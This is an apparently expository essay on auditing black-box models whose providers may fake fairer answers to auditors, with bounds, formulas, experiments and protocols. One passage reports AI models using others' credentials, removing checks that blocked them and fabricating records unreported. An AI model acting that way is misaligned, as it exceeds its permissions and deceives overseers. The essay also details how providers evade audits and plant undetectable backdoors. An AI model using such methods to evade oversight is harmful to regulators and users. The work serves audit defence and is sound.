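### Choosing queries to find a trigger

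If the trigger can occur in the audit, an auditor may do better than random sampling by guessing what the trigger could be. Suppose there are 10,000 postcodes of equal size and a lender's model refuses everybody from one of them. A regulator that submits one very strong application from each postcode will find it with 10,000 queries, while 30,000 random queries give a 95% chance of finding it. But if the model refuses only one of 50 occupations within that postcode, checking every combination takes 500,000 queries. The regulator also has to think of testing postcodes and occupations.

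An adaptive auditor chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, which helps only if those answers contain information about where the trigger is. Srivastava's second bound covers a case in which they don't. The trigger inputs are scattered at random, so every new query hits one with probability e, however cleverly the auditor chooses it. The probability of any hit in m queries is then at most m × e, and:

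average error ≥ (eL / 4) × (1 − m × e)

This result is much weaker than the one for random queries, because it contains e where the other contains d. In the example with 1,000 queries, it guarantees an error of only about 0.002 percentage points. Inputs scattered at random are on average as rare in real use as in the audit, so an auditor who declared the model safe without testing it would typically be off by about 0.01 points. The bound therefore shows that adaptive search may fail to find a rare behaviour, but not that it can miss a large amount of harm.

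The preprint uses cryptography to show that, under standard but unproven assumptions, a model can behave unsafely in use while no efficient auditor can detect this by queries alone. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had shown a similar result for behaviour planted during training.

Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a peer-reviewed paper, prove a limit on adaptive search that needs no cryptography. Their auditor wants to count the inputs on which a model fails, out of 2ⁿ possible inputs. If T is the number of queries and M the error the auditor will accept in the count, no method can succeed with a probability of two thirds for every model in the class when:

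T × (2M + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ / 4

The proof compares a perfect model with one that fails on a single block of 2M + 1 neighbouring inputs at a random position. With n = 20 there are just over a million inputs. An auditor who sends 1,000 queries has at most a 25% chance of hitting a block of 261 failures, and if all the queries miss it, the answers match those of the perfect model.

The failing model is also very simple, since it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers. A provider restricted to simple models can therefore still easily supply one that fails on a few inputs nobody tested. The restriction gives much more protection for the parity gap, because a simple model cannot easily favour one group overall while matching hundreds of audited answers.

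### When the trigger leaves traces

Some model classes make errors easy to find. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which take a string of zeros and ones and report whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, even if their rules differ in only one position. If the auditor knows that the model is a parity function and which one it should be, ten random queries will reveal a wrong one 99.9% of the time.

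Language models are less orderly, but their failures often leave traces too. The same query can produce different answers each time, and Jones and colleagues found that many queries that usually get a harmless answer have a small chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the elicitation probability. If it is 1%, a single answer will almost always look fine, but 300 answers to the same query have a 95% chance of including a harmful one. (Repeating a query to the lender's classifier would reveal nothing, because it always gives the same answer.)

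Jones and colleagues use these small probabilities to forecast failures that have not yet occurred. They measure the elicitation probability of every test query, take the ten highest scores, and fit a line to how the highest scores rise as the number of queries grows. They then extend the line to forecast the risk among many more queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across the settings where they forecast the risk from the single most dangerous query, the method underestimated it 34% of the time.

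Most of these experiments read the probabilities of particular outputs directly from the model, which an outside auditor often cannot do. Sampling answers also works but takes many more queries. The method also assumes that test queries and users' queries come from the same distribution, so it is useful for detecting accidental failures but much less useful against a provider that recognises the test. It cannot extrapolate if the harmful answer has a probability of exactly zero whenever the trigger is absent.

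Auditors can also automate the search. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to look for misbehaviour in its models. According to Infobae, the agents found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that blocked them, and made up records without telling the user. These results are encouraging for targeted search, but OpenAI was examining its own models and had no reason to hide anything from its agents.

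### Reading the hidden switch

An auditor with internal access could try to observe the switch directly. Srivastava assumes a probe, a program that inspects the model's internal state and guesses whether the switch is on. Let α₁ be the share of trigger inputs that the probe flags and α₀ the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone. The quality of the probe is γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect probe and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. To estimate the harm in use to within t, with a probability of failure of at most δ, the preprint gives a sufficient number of samples:

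m ≥ 18 / (γ²t²) × ln(12/δ)

The auditor needs this many inputs from real use and the same number from the audit distribution. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, and t and δ are both 0.05, the auditor needs about 62,000 inputs from each source. The formula does not include the trigger rate in the audit, so a rare trigger no longer seems to be an obstacle.

However, the formula is unreliable because the preprint's correction for the probe's mistakes is wrong in general. Suppose triggers make up 10% of real use and are the only inputs that cause harm, so the true harm is 0.10. With the same probe, the preprint's estimate approaches about 0.01 as the auditor collects more samples.

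The comparison with query access is also unfair, because Srivastava gives inputs from real use only to the auditor with a probe. An auditor who has such inputs, gets the model's real answers to them and can score the harm in each answer doesn't need a probe, because averaging the scores for about 740 randomly chosen inputs gives the same accuracy with the same confidence.

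## Checking answers against the auditor's own labelled data

An auditor who knows the right answers to some of its questions can check the model's accuracy as well as the parity gap. Suppose the regulator has 400 old loan applications from other lenders and knows which applicants repaid. If the audited lender changes its answers to make the two groups look equal, some of them will probably become wrong. The regulator therefore has reason to suspect a lender that makes far more mistakes than other lenders do.

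Garcia Bourrée and colleagues developed this idea into a formal method for auditing a provider that may answer the auditor differently from its users. In a plain summary, they describe the method as just looking at the accuracy of the answers.

### Fair answers and plausible answers

Before the audit, the auditor chooses a prior, the set of models it could reasonably expect to encounter. It cannot see whether the provider's answers are the model's real ones, so it checks whether they could have come from a model in the prior. The provider passes only if its answers meet this condition and are fair.

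Many kinds of knowledge can serve as a prior, such as Yan and Zhang's declared model class or the set of models that resemble one the auditor has trained on public data. Answers that users received from the same provider would make a better prior, but the auditor often cannot get them.

In this framework, the provider receives all the queries at once and knows that they come from the auditor. It computes its real answers, changes some of them and returns the full set. This is the worst case for the auditor, because the provider can adjust all the answers together. Deceiving the auditor would be harder if the provider did not know which queries were part of the audit.

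The theory rests on two assumptions, which Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call axioms. One is that the provider's real model is always in the prior, whether or not the provider is honest. If this holds, the auditor never accuses an honest provider. But the auditor cannot check it, because it never sees the real model. For example, a regulator that has only dealt with large banks may find a small lender's honest answers implausible. Widening the prior can avoid this, but it also makes more false answers look plausible.

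The other assumption is that the prior contains at least one fair model. Otherwise the auditor could conclude that the provider is unfair without sending any queries. The assumption can easily fail when the groups repay at different rates. If 70% of the applicants in group A repaid and 30% in group B, any answers with a parity gap of zero are wrong for at least 80 of the 400 applicants, or 20%. If the regulator considers an error rate above 10% implausible, no lender can pass both the parity test and the accuracy test.

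### A prior that the provider knows

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a prior gives no protection if the provider knows it. The provider knows the fairness measure, so it knows which models are fair. If it also knows the prior, it can find a model that is both fair and consistent with the prior, since the proof assumes at least one exists. It can then answer the audit with that model and pass both tests, whatever model it uses for its customers.

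If the provider knows the auditor's prior, it can deceive the auditor regardless of the number of queries or the kind of knowledge behind the prior. For example, both sides know a declared model class by definition, so a lender can pick a fair model from the class for the audit and serve a different one. A public dataset or a published model has the same weakness.

Keeping the prior secret also has limits. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point out that any method that makes a model fairer can also be used to fake an audit. A dishonest lender can apply such a method only to the answers it sends to the auditor, while an honest lender applies it to the model its customers use. If both send the same answers, the auditor cannot tell them apart with any prior. A secret prior therefore helps only because the dishonest provider has to guess which fair answers will look plausible, and may guess wrong.

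### Labelled data as the prior

The prior that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose is a private set of inputs with known correct answers, or labels. A model is in the prior if:

share of wrong answers on the auditor's labelled data < t

where t is a threshold that the auditor chooses. With 400 applications and t = 10%, the lender's answers are plausible if fewer than 40 are wrong. Godinot writes the audit out as a short procedure: send the inputs, compute the error rate and the parity gap, and pass the provider if both are below their limits. As printed, the procedure compares the signed gap with its limit, so a large gap in favour of the other group would pass. An auditor should use the size of the gap instead.

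The labels must stay private because of the theorem about known priors. Suppose 120 applicants in group A repaid and 100 in group B, so the labels have a gap of 0.10. A lender that knows the labels can return them as its answers with ten changed. The gap then falls to 0.05 and only 2.5% of the answers are wrong, so the lender looks excellent on both measures, however bad its real model is.

Keeping only the threshold secret would not help. The lender can send the fair answers that differ least from the labels, and these pass whenever any fair answers do. The inputs can't stay secret, since the auditor has to send them to the lender. If the lender can look up the same applicants at a credit bureau, it can recover the labels. It has more time to do this if the regulator reuses the applications next year.

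Garcia Bourrée and colleagues assume that a provider without the labels starts from its real answers and changes as few as possible until the gap is zero. They call this the optimal manipulation. This is sensible if the deployed model is also the provider's best guess at the labels. But the auditor compares the answers with the labels, not with the deployed model, so a lender that knowingly uses an inaccurate model for group B would do better to train a more accurate one just for the audit.

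### The geometry of detection

We can calculate how often the test catches a false set of answers by treating each set of n answers as a point in n-dimensional space, with a coordinate of 1 for each "approve" and 0 for each "refuse". The distance between two points is the square root of the number of answers on which they differ.

The plausible lists then lie in a ball whose centre is the list of labels. From here on, t is the radius of this ball, so a limit of 40 errors gives t = √40, or about 6.3. The lists with a parity gap of zero lie on a plane, and d is the distance from the centre of the ball to that plane.

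The provider's real answers are a point somewhere in the ball. To appear fair, the provider replaces them with the nearest point on the plane. If that point is outside the ball, the auditor detects the manipulation.

The plane cuts the ball in a disc with radius √(t² − d²). The provider escapes detection if its starting point is directly above or below this disc, which means that the point is inside a cylinder that stands on the disc. The part of the cylinder inside the ball consists of a straight piece of height 2d and a rounded cap at each end. If every point in the ball is equally likely to be the provider's real model, then:

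detection rate = 1 − (straight piece + two caps) / ball

Substituting the standard volume formulas gives:

detection rate = 1 − (1/Wₙ) × [∫ sinⁿθ dθ + (d/t) × (1 − d²/t²)^((n−1)/2)]

The integral runs from 0 to arccos(d/t) and comes from the caps. The other term in the square brackets comes from the straight piece. Wₙ is the same integral taken from 0 to π/2.

The formula in the paper has a minus sign where this one has a plus. For n = 3 and d/t = 0.5, W₃ is 0.667, the integral is 0.208 and the other term is 0.375. The minus sign then gives a detection rate of 125%, which is impossible, while the plus sign gives 12.5%, which agrees with the geometry because the rate in three dimensions is (d/t)³. The proof in the appendix correctly subtracts both volumes at first, but the sign goes wrong when a common factor is taken out of the two terms. The minus sign also appears in the conference-format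 copy that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues released and in Theorem 2.2 of Godinot's thesis. The error is easy to miss because the only special cases that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues check are d = 0 and d = t, and the term with the wrong sign is zero in both.

The error carries over to the lower bound on the detection rate that both works derive for even n. For n = 2 and d/t = 0.5, the bound is 55%, but the true rate is 5.8%. Godinot also uses the bound to advise auditors that large labelled datasets should be close to parity. However, the corrected rate always rises with d/t, so data closer to parity make detection less likely. For n = 400, the bound peaks at 48% when d/t is about 0.05, where the corrected formula gives about 20%.

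### Equal labels and tight thresholds

If the labels have a parity gap of zero, then d = 0 and the detection rate is zero. The plane of fair answers passes through the centre of the ball, so a provider that moves onto the plane either moves closer to the labels or stays the same distance from them.

This weakness is serious because it can hide a kind of discrimination that a regulator especially wants to find. Suppose 120 applicants in each group would repay. The lender approves all 120 in group A but uses a higher cut-off for group B and approves only 100 of the 120. Its real answers contain 20 errors and a gap of 0.10. If it approves the other 20 during the audit, both the errors and the gap disappear. Its false answers are more accurate than its real ones, so an accuracy test gives the regulator no reason to suspect anything.

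At the other extreme, the threshold can be so tight that d = t. The ball then touches the plane at a single point, and any provider that moves onto the plane almost certainly lands outside the ball, so the detection rate is 100%. But an honest provider with a fair model would fail too. Even the point of contact is excluded, because the definition requires the error to be strictly below the threshold. The prior therefore contains no fair model, which contradicts the second assumption.

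Between these extremes, the detection rate depends on d/t and the number of queries. With 400 applications, two groups of equal size and a limit of 10% errors, the corrected formula gives a detection rate of 6% for a label gap of 0.02, 53% for 0.05 and 98% for 0.10. The auditor could try to raise d by choosing applications with more unequal labels, but Garcia Bourrée and colleagues note that a specially chosen sample can bias the estimates of fairness and accuracy.

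Even the corrected figures are hard to trust, because they depend on the assumption that all points in the ball are equally likely. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues make this assumption because the auditor does not know how real models are distributed. But in 400 dimensions, half the volume of a ball lies in the outermost 0.2% of its radius. The assumption therefore implies that nearly every provider makes almost exactly as many errors as the auditor allows, and so has almost no room to add more.

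A more accurate lender can change enough answers to hide its gap and still pass. Suppose its real answers contain 20 errors out of 400 and a gap of 0.10. To bring the gap to zero, it changes 20 answers, 19 of them right and one wrong. It now has 38 errors, which is under the limit of 40, so it passes. The formula gave 98% for labels with the same gap.

The geometry also has an error in the other direction, because the nearest point on the plane usually contains fractional answers, such as 0.95 of an approval. With a gap of 0.10, the provider would lower every answer in group A by 0.05 and raise every answer in group B by 0.05, a move of length 1. A lender that can only say yes or no has to change 20 whole answers, a move of about 4.5. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues conclude that an auditor can always calculate its detection rate in advance. That would require knowing how accurate real providers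 are and how they choose which answers to change.

### Experiments on photographs and census records

In their experiments, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues avoided the uniform distribution by training actual models and manipulating their answers. They used two datasets. ACSEmployment comes from US census data, here for Minnesota in 2018. The models predict whether a person between 16 and 90 has a job, and the groups are people recorded as "white alone" and everyone else. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. The models predict whether the person is smiling or has high cheekbones, and the groups are men and women.

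They trained gradient-boosted trees and logistic regression on the census data, and a small image-recognition network on the photographs. This gave four combinations of model and task. To manipulate the answers, they adapted four published methods for making models fairer:

- ROC mitigation changes the answers about which the model is least certain.
- Threshold manipulation uses different cut-offs for the two groups.
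- Label transport adjusts the model's scores so that their distribution is similar in both groups.
- Linear relaxation trains a model under a fairness constraint.

The main measure is concealable unfairness, the difference between the parity gap in the real answers and the gap in the manipulated ones. The first comparison did not yet require the answers to pass the accuracy test. The manipulations changed the gap by 10 to 20 percentage points, and almost all of them could hide the entire gap of the most unfair honest model. The honest models' error rates ranged from about 10% to about 20%, depending on the task and the model.

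The second experiment added the accuracy test. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained a set of models for each task and used the error rate of the most accurate one as the threshold. Using audit sets of 100 to 5,000 inputs, they looked for the largest gap a provider could hide while staying below this threshold.

In the smiling case, the concealable gap fell towards zero as the audit set grew. In the other three cases, it stayed above zero even with the largest audit sets. Linear relaxation and ROC mitigation were the most effective manipulations. So labelled data can be enough to stop this kind of deception, but only one of the four cases shows this.

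The threshold in this experiment is also stricter than a real auditor could use. Any honest provider whose model is less accurate than the best one would exceed it, which violates the assumption that honest models are always in the prior. The experiment does not measure how many honest providers the auditor would accuse. With a more lenient threshold, providers could have hidden more.

### Why noisy labels leave room to cheat

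Godinot suggests that the difference between the tasks comes from noise in the labels. People mostly agree on whether someone in a photograph is smiling, but they agree less on whether someone has high cheekbones. Employment is also hard to predict from just a few facts, because of two people with the same age, gender and race, one may have a job and the other may not. Where the labels are noisy, even a good model makes many errors, and the auditor has to allow for them.

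A rough calculation shows why this helps the provider. Let s be the difference between the threshold and the provider's honest error rate, and let p be the share of the changed answers that were right before the provider changed them. Each change adds an error with probability p and removes one with probability 1 − p. For two groups of equal size, the largest gap the provider can hide without exceeding the threshold is therefore about:

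concealable gap = 2s / (2p − 1)

Suppose the lender is two percentage points below the threshold. It can hide a gap of 0.05 if 90% of the answers it changes were right, and a gap of 0.20 if it picks borderline applicants, for whom only 60% of its answers were right. When the labels for borderline cases are nearly random, p is close to one half and changing those answers barely lowers accuracy. This would explain why ROC mitigation works so well, since it changes the answers for which the model's confidence was lowest.

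The formula does not include the size of the audit set. With a larger set, the auditor can measure the error rate more precisely, but borderline cases remain just as unclear. This is consistent with the three cases in which the concealable gap stayed above zero.

The label-noise explanation is still only a hypothesis, because the tasks differ in other ways too and none of the experiments varied the noise alone. One test would be to flip some of the smiling labels at random and see whether the concealable gap still falls to zero.

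### Honest mistakes and biased labels

A lender can fail the accuracy test because it lied or because its model is bad. It can also fail because its customers differ from the people in the auditor's data, or because the labels contain mistakes. The auditor can't identify the cause from the error rate alone. A failed test is therefore a good reason to investigate the lender, but weak evidence of deception on its own.

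Chance causes some false accusations as well. If an honest lender has a true error rate of 10% and the threshold is also 10%, about half of random audit sets will put it over the threshold. To reduce this to 5% of audits, the regulator has to raise the threshold to about 12.5% with 400 applications, or 10.7% with 5,000. A larger audit set helps because it lets the auditor set a tighter threshold without accusing more honest providers.

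But it cannot remove the differences between honest providers. If honest lenders have error rates between 10% and 15%, the threshold has to be at least 15% to avoid accusing any of them. At that threshold, the most accurate lender can add five percentage points of error without being flagged. By the formula above, it can hide a gap of about 0.125 even if 90% of the answers it changes were right. The lenders with the best models therefore have the most room to cheat, and a regulator that lowers the threshold to stop them will accuse honest lenders with less accurate models.

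Garcia Bourrée and colleagues suggest two ways to choose the threshold. The auditor can start from the error rate of the best known models for the task, as a minimum, or train a range of models itself and measure their accuracy. The second approach, which they leave for future work, gives a better idea of what an honest but ordinary provider might achieve.

Biased labels are a deeper problem, because the method treats the labels as the truth. A regulator cannot observe whether rejected applicants would have repaid, so it may use loan officers' past decisions as labels instead. Suppose 120 people in each group would repay, but the officers approved all 120 in group A and only 80 of the 120 in group B. A model that approves exactly the people who would repay differs from 40 of the 400 labels. With a limit of 10%, the regulator rejects the model as implausible, although it is fair and perfectly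 accurate.

No other fair model would pass either, since any answers with a gap of zero differ from at least 40 of these labels. If the regulator raises the limit to 12%, the honest lender passes. However, a lender that copies the officers' decisions for its customers but approves another 40 people in group B during the audit also passes. If it picks the 40 who would have repaid, its answers are identical to the honest lender's.

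The method is not limited to simple models, but it needs questions with known answers. An auditor could collect labelled cases for a language model that screens job applications much as it would for a classifier. Open-ended advice often has no single correct reply, so the auditor would first have to decide what counts as an error. The experiments include no language model, so it is unknown how much unfairness a language model's provider could hide from such a test.

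## Comparing what the auditor receives with what users receive

Comparing the answers a lender gives the auditor with the decisions its customers received would expose false answers. Testing the answers against labelled data will not expose them if they are more accurate than the lender's real decisions.

An auditor can sometimes get some of these decisions. The regulator could submit the same application through the audit channel and the lender's public website. An honest lender that takes the website application for an ordinary customer's should give the same decision both times. The regulator can make this comparison without knowing which applicants would have repaid. Suppose the lender changed ten of its 400 audit answers. If the regulator repeats about 100 randomly chosen applications on the website, it has a 95% chance of including at least one of the ten.

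### Where user answers come from

Scraping means using a program to collect what a website shows its visitors. It takes little effort once the program works, and it can collect social media posts but not private loan decisions, which the site doesn't display. Many platforms prohibit scraping in their terms, and it misses anything removed before the program runs.

An auditor can also create test accounts and record what they receive. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, did this with one account on Instagram and one on TikTok. They saved each post when the platform recommended it, so later deletions did not affect their data, and they collected no private data from real people. Collecting just over 4,000 posts took over 200 hours of scrolling, or about three minutes per post. The accounts interacted mainly with political content during two election campaigns,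 so their feeds are weak evidence of what a football fan would have seen.

Data donation avoids artificial behaviour because real users hand over copies of what they received, but these volunteers may differ from other users. Borrowers who feel a lender treated them badly are probably more willing to share their refusal letters, which would make the lender look stricter than it is. Donated records also contain personal information, and some of the content they refer to may be gone by the time the auditor looks it up.

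Legal risks vary with the source. Test accounts can breach a platform's terms, and Bekavac and Mayer had to justify theirs against specific clauses. A regulator that sends invented applications to a lender's website may need legal authority, since a false loan application can be a crime. Official research access also has conditions, such as TikTok's requirement that researchers refresh their data at least every 30 days and delete anything its research interface no longer returns. An auditor who complies may have to destroy evidence of what the interface used to contain.

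### The two-source method

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, turned the comparison into a statistical test. (The paper has since acquired a new title, and its current version presents the method as a way to relax the need for labelled data.) The auditor's second source is a "trusted stream", which contains the provider's real answers and which the provider does not manipulate. The audit then goes as follows:

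1. The provider opens an audit channel, and the auditor sends its queries there.
2. The provider answers either with its real model or with a fairer substitute.
3. The auditor calculates the ratio of the two groups' approval rates and checks it against the four-fifths rule.
4. The auditor collects answers from the trusted stream, works out what the audit channel should have returned in each case, and counts the mismatches.
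5. The auditor flags the provider as unfair if the ratio is below 80%, and as manipulative if there are more mismatches than chance can explain.

The fourth step is difficult because the two sources rarely have the same format. A hiring tool's audit channel may have a field for gender, while its public form accepts only a résumé. The auditor then has to guess gender from the first name, and a wrong guess produces a mismatch even if the provider is honest. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call this translation rule a consistency proxy. Let p be the share of cases that it translates correctly, and g the share of the compared answers that the provider has changed. Then:

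mismatch rate = g × p + (1 − g) × (1 − p)

The first term covers changed answers that the proxy translates correctly, and the second covers honest answers that it gets wrong. With p = 94.2%, an honest provider has a mismatch rate of 5.8%. In 127 comparisons that makes about seven mismatches on average, and more than 12 in only 3.3% of audits. An auditor who flags providers with more than 12 therefore rarely accuses an honest one. (The printed protocol also flags a provider with exactly 12, which raises the rate of false accusations to 6.6%, above the intended 5%.)

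The method's main guarantee is meant to cover every provider that breaks the rule. A provider that changes few answers fails the fairness test, and one that changes enough to pass produces too many mismatches. To plan the audit, the auditor needs to know how many answers "enough" is. The paper's formula for this gives a negative number, because the proof replaces the provider's real ratio with the legal limit, and a provider exactly at the limit has nothing to hide. Leaving out sampling error, the calculation should be:

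share of refused group B applicants to approve = (0.8 − R) / (1/a − R)

Here R is the real ratio and a is the approval rate in group A. If the lender approves 60% of group A and 40% of group B, R is 0.67 and the lender has to approve 13% of the group B applicants it would normally refuse. If R is 0.79, about 1% is enough. The number of comparisons needed therefore depends on how small a violation the regulator wants to catch, and no fixed number is enough for every violation.

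### How well the comparison detects lies

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues had no access to a real audit channel, so they simulated one with the AdultIncome data. Their public model approved women at 24% of the rate for men. The audit version approved some of the women whom the public model refused. The researchers gave each person one of 20 popular French first names, and guessing gender from the last letter of the name was correct 94.2% of the time. In a real population, with many more names, it might be correct less often.

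With 127 comparisons out of a total of 750 queries, the auditor caught the basic manipulation 70% of the time. Three other methods of manipulation gave different results:

| How the provider makes the audit answers look fair | Manipulation rate needed to pass | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Approves refused women with a fixed probability | 32% | 70% |
| Raises women's scores | 54% | 57% |
| Approves the refused women with the highest scores | 30% | 37% |
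| Approves refused women independently at random | 36% | 80% |

These detection rates are only a rough guide. For a manipulation rate of 32%, the formula above gives a detection rate of almost 100%, not 70%. Part of the difference may be because the simulated provider changed 32% of the answers for refused women, which is a smaller share of all the answers compared. But the formula depends only on how many answers the provider changes, so it cannot explain why detection drops to 37% when the provider picks the women with the highest scores. The paper also describes the first and last methods in the table in nearly the same words, yet their detection rates differ by ten percentage points.

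The auditor caught the basic manipulation every time with about 340 comparisons. However, comparisons use up queries that would otherwise measure fairness, and at that setting the paper's margin of error for the fairness estimate is 57%. The regulator would know that the provider had lied but have little idea how unfair its model was. On COMPAS, where the public model was far more unequal, the auditor was almost certain to detect the manipulation with almost any split of queries between the two tasks, because the provider had to change so many answers.

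Small lies are much harder to catch with an imperfect proxy. The lender that changes ten of its 400 answers has g = 2.5%, which raises the mismatch rate from 5.8% to 8.0%. With 127 comparisons, the regulator would catch it only 22% of the time. For a 95% chance, the regulator would need about 1,400 comparisons, whereas about 100 would be enough with perfect matching.

The regulator must also know the proxy's accuracy, p, precisely. If the proxy is right 92% of the time instead of 94.2%, an honest lender has the same 8.0% mismatch rate as the lying one, and more data will not help the regulator tell them apart. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that the test fails if the provider supplies p, since the provider can understate it until its lies pass as proxy errors. They recommend estimating p from sources such as a national census. They also claim that no amount of data can make up for a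 proxy below a minimum quality, but their own formula implies that any proxy that is right more than half the time will work with enough data, if the regulator knows p exactly.

### What a mismatch proves

For social media data, where the official interface and the website should contain the same posts, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues set p to 1 and treat any discrepancy as a sign of intentional manipulation. This rule is too strict because some discrepancies come from delays. TikTok's interface for researchers can take up to 48 hours to include a new video, and its view counts can be up to ten days old. An auditor who applied the rule would mistake these delays for deception.

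In other systems, answers can differ for other innocent reasons. A website may personalise its answers, use the visitor's location, or run an experiment on some of its customers. A lender may have received an updated credit report between the two applications. Output can also vary at random. If a language model approves a borderline application 70% of the time, two runs on that application will give different answers in 42% of cases, even if the provider is honest.

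The auditor can measure much of this noise by comparing the user channel with itself. It submits each application twice on the website, from similar accounts at about the same time, and once on the audit channel. If the two website answers differ in 6% of cases, and the website and audit answers also differ in 6%, noise alone could account for the difference between the channels.

The direction of the mismatches is also informative. Suppose ten applications get different decisions, and in all ten the audit channel approved a group B applicant whom the website refused. If each mismatch were equally likely to go either way, this would happen in about one in 1,000 such audits. Random noise is therefore a poor explanation, but a permanent technical difference between the channels could still be the cause. For example, the website might use the applicant's postcode, which the audit form leaves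 out, and the postcode might count against group B.

In that case the lender has not lied, but it should not pass either. A regulator can reject the audit result on the mismatch alone. To punish the lender for deception, the regulator would usually have to show that the lender knew about the mismatch.

### Recorded cases

Audit data can give a false picture for several reasons. I will not do for all of them to be called manipulation.

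## Hiding from the provider which queries count

A provider that knows which queries an audit depends on can pass by changing very few answers. For example, changing two answers in a balanced set of 400 can hide an excess gap of 0.01.

Malay Mail's *‘Not findable’* (2026) describes internal documents, reviewed by Reuters, on how Meta responded when regulators in Japan searched its public ad library for scams. Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan searched for most in the library, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. One memo reported that they found no such ads on the last four days of the effort. Meta's spokesperson replied that this was not misleading, because the company also removes the ads from its platforms. But the regulators' results were no longer a good indication of the scams that searches for other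 keywords would have found.

If the regulators had secretly drawn their keywords from a list of 10,000, Meta would have had to clean up the results for the whole list. Godinot and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to machine learning models with oblivious audits, in which the provider answers queries without learning which ones the auditor chose.

### Counting the changed answers

To pass, a provider that knows the audit set must change at least (gap − limit) × n_min answers, where n_min is the size of the smaller group in that set. Suppose the regulator's limit is 0.08 and a lender approves 60% of group A and 50% of group B, a gap of 0.10. With 200 applications from each group, the lender has to change 0.02 × 200 = 4 answers, for example by approving four group B applicants whom its model refuses.

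The count assumes that the provider can override any single answer. If it had to retrain its model instead, it might need more changes, because retraining also affects other applicants. Stricter fairness measures can make cheating easier. For example, if half of each group would repay and the regulator compares approval rates only among those applicants, each group shrinks to 100 and two changes are enough to hide the same excess.

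### Verification queries

To catch these changes, the auditor can include verification queries, whose true answers it already knows from another source. (Godinot and colleagues also call them canaries.) It detects the manipulation if the provider changes the answer to at least one of them. With m changed answers among n queries, and k verification queries:

probability of detection = 1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k

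Here q is the effectiveness of the verification queries, meaning the probability that the provider cannot tell a verification query from the other queries. If the provider recognises one, it can answer that query truthfully.

With five verification queries and q = 0.8, the regulator has about a 4% chance of catching the lender that changes four answers out of 400. For a 95% chance, the regulator would need about 370 verification queries, nearly the whole audit set, and would then hardly need the lender's answers.

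Godinot and colleagues suggest getting the true answers from crowd workers or from the provider's public interface. Only the public interface fits the formula, which uses the model's real answers, because crowd workers supply the correct answers instead. One of the credit models in their experiments is right 82% of the time. If an auditor treated every wrong answer as manipulation, they would accuse an honest provider of this model 63% of the time with just five verification queries. An auditor can use private labelled data to compare error rates, but a single wrong answer doesn't prove manipulation.

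### Fetching an answer without revealing which one

Private information retrieval is a way to fetch one entry from a database without its owner learning which entry it was. Early methods used several servers that must not share what they see, which doesn't suit an audit where one company would run all of them. Henzinger, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *One Server for the Price of Two*, describe a fast method that needs only one server. In an audit it would work like this:

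1. The provider arranges its answers in a square table, with 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse".
2. The auditor wants the answer in row 2, column 3. It writes down one number for each column, a 1 for column 3 and a 0 for every other column.
3. The auditor encrypts each number separately and sends the list. The encryption includes random noise, so the provider cannot tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1.
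4. For each row, the provider multiplies every answer by the encrypted number for its column and adds up the results. It sends back one encrypted total per row.
5. The auditor decrypts the totals and reads the one for row 2.

If row 2 contains the answers 1, 0, 1, 1, its total is 1×0 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 1×0 = 1, which is the answer in column 3 because all the other answers are multiplied by 0.

The method needs an encryption scheme that allows the provider to add up numbers it cannot read. Henzinger and colleagues use one in which:

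encrypted number = a·s + e + Δ × message

The list of random numbers a is public, s is the auditor's secret key, e is a small random error and Δ is a large constant. To decrypt a number, the auditor subtracts a·s and rounds away the error. Without s, the provider would have to solve a large system of linear equations, each with a small error, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. The sum of two encrypted numbers decrypts to the sum of their messages, as long as the errors stay small compared with Δ.

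The provider has to process the whole table for every query, because if it could skip an entry, it would know that the auditor had not asked for that entry. It can do most of the work before the first query arrives, and the program then processes about 10 gigabytes per second on one processor core. The auditor must first download a summary of the table, which is 121 megabytes for a one-gigabyte table. *ZipPIR* (2026) describes a method that processes about 3 gigabytes per second and doesn't require the user to store anything.

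This is secure only if the provider follows the procedure. A dishonest lender could use a different table for each query, or corrupt half the entries and wait for a reaction. If the regulator complains about a faulty reply, the lender learns that the query was about an application in the corrupted half. By repeating this a few times, it could narrow down the audit set considerably.

de Castro and Lee (2024), in *VeriSimplePIR*, prevent both attacks. The provider sends a commitment, which fixes the contents of the table before the first query. The auditor then secretly picks random subsets of the rows and, through an encrypted exchange, obtains the sum of the rows in each subset. It uses these sums to check every later reply. An incorrect reply passes the check for any one subset at most half the time, so with 40 subsets it passes less than once in a trillion attempts. If a reply ever fails,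 the provider may have learned something about the subsets, and the auditor has to pick new ones.

### The oblivious audit

The protocol of Godinot and colleagues combines private retrieval with verification queries:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a candidate set, a large set of inputs that represents the people the model affects. Either side can propose it, and the other can ask for additions or removals.
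2. The provider runs its model on every candidate, stores the answers in a table and commits to the table.
3. The auditor secretly draws a random audit set from the candidates and includes its verification queries.
4. The auditor retrieves these answers privately, calculates the parity gap and checks the verification queries.

Private retrieval takes much less computation than running the model on encrypted inputs. Encrypted inputs would hide the queries completely, without any candidate set, but a neural network would need encrypted calculations for each layer. Retrieval needs only one multiplication of the stored table per query, whatever kind of model produced the answers.

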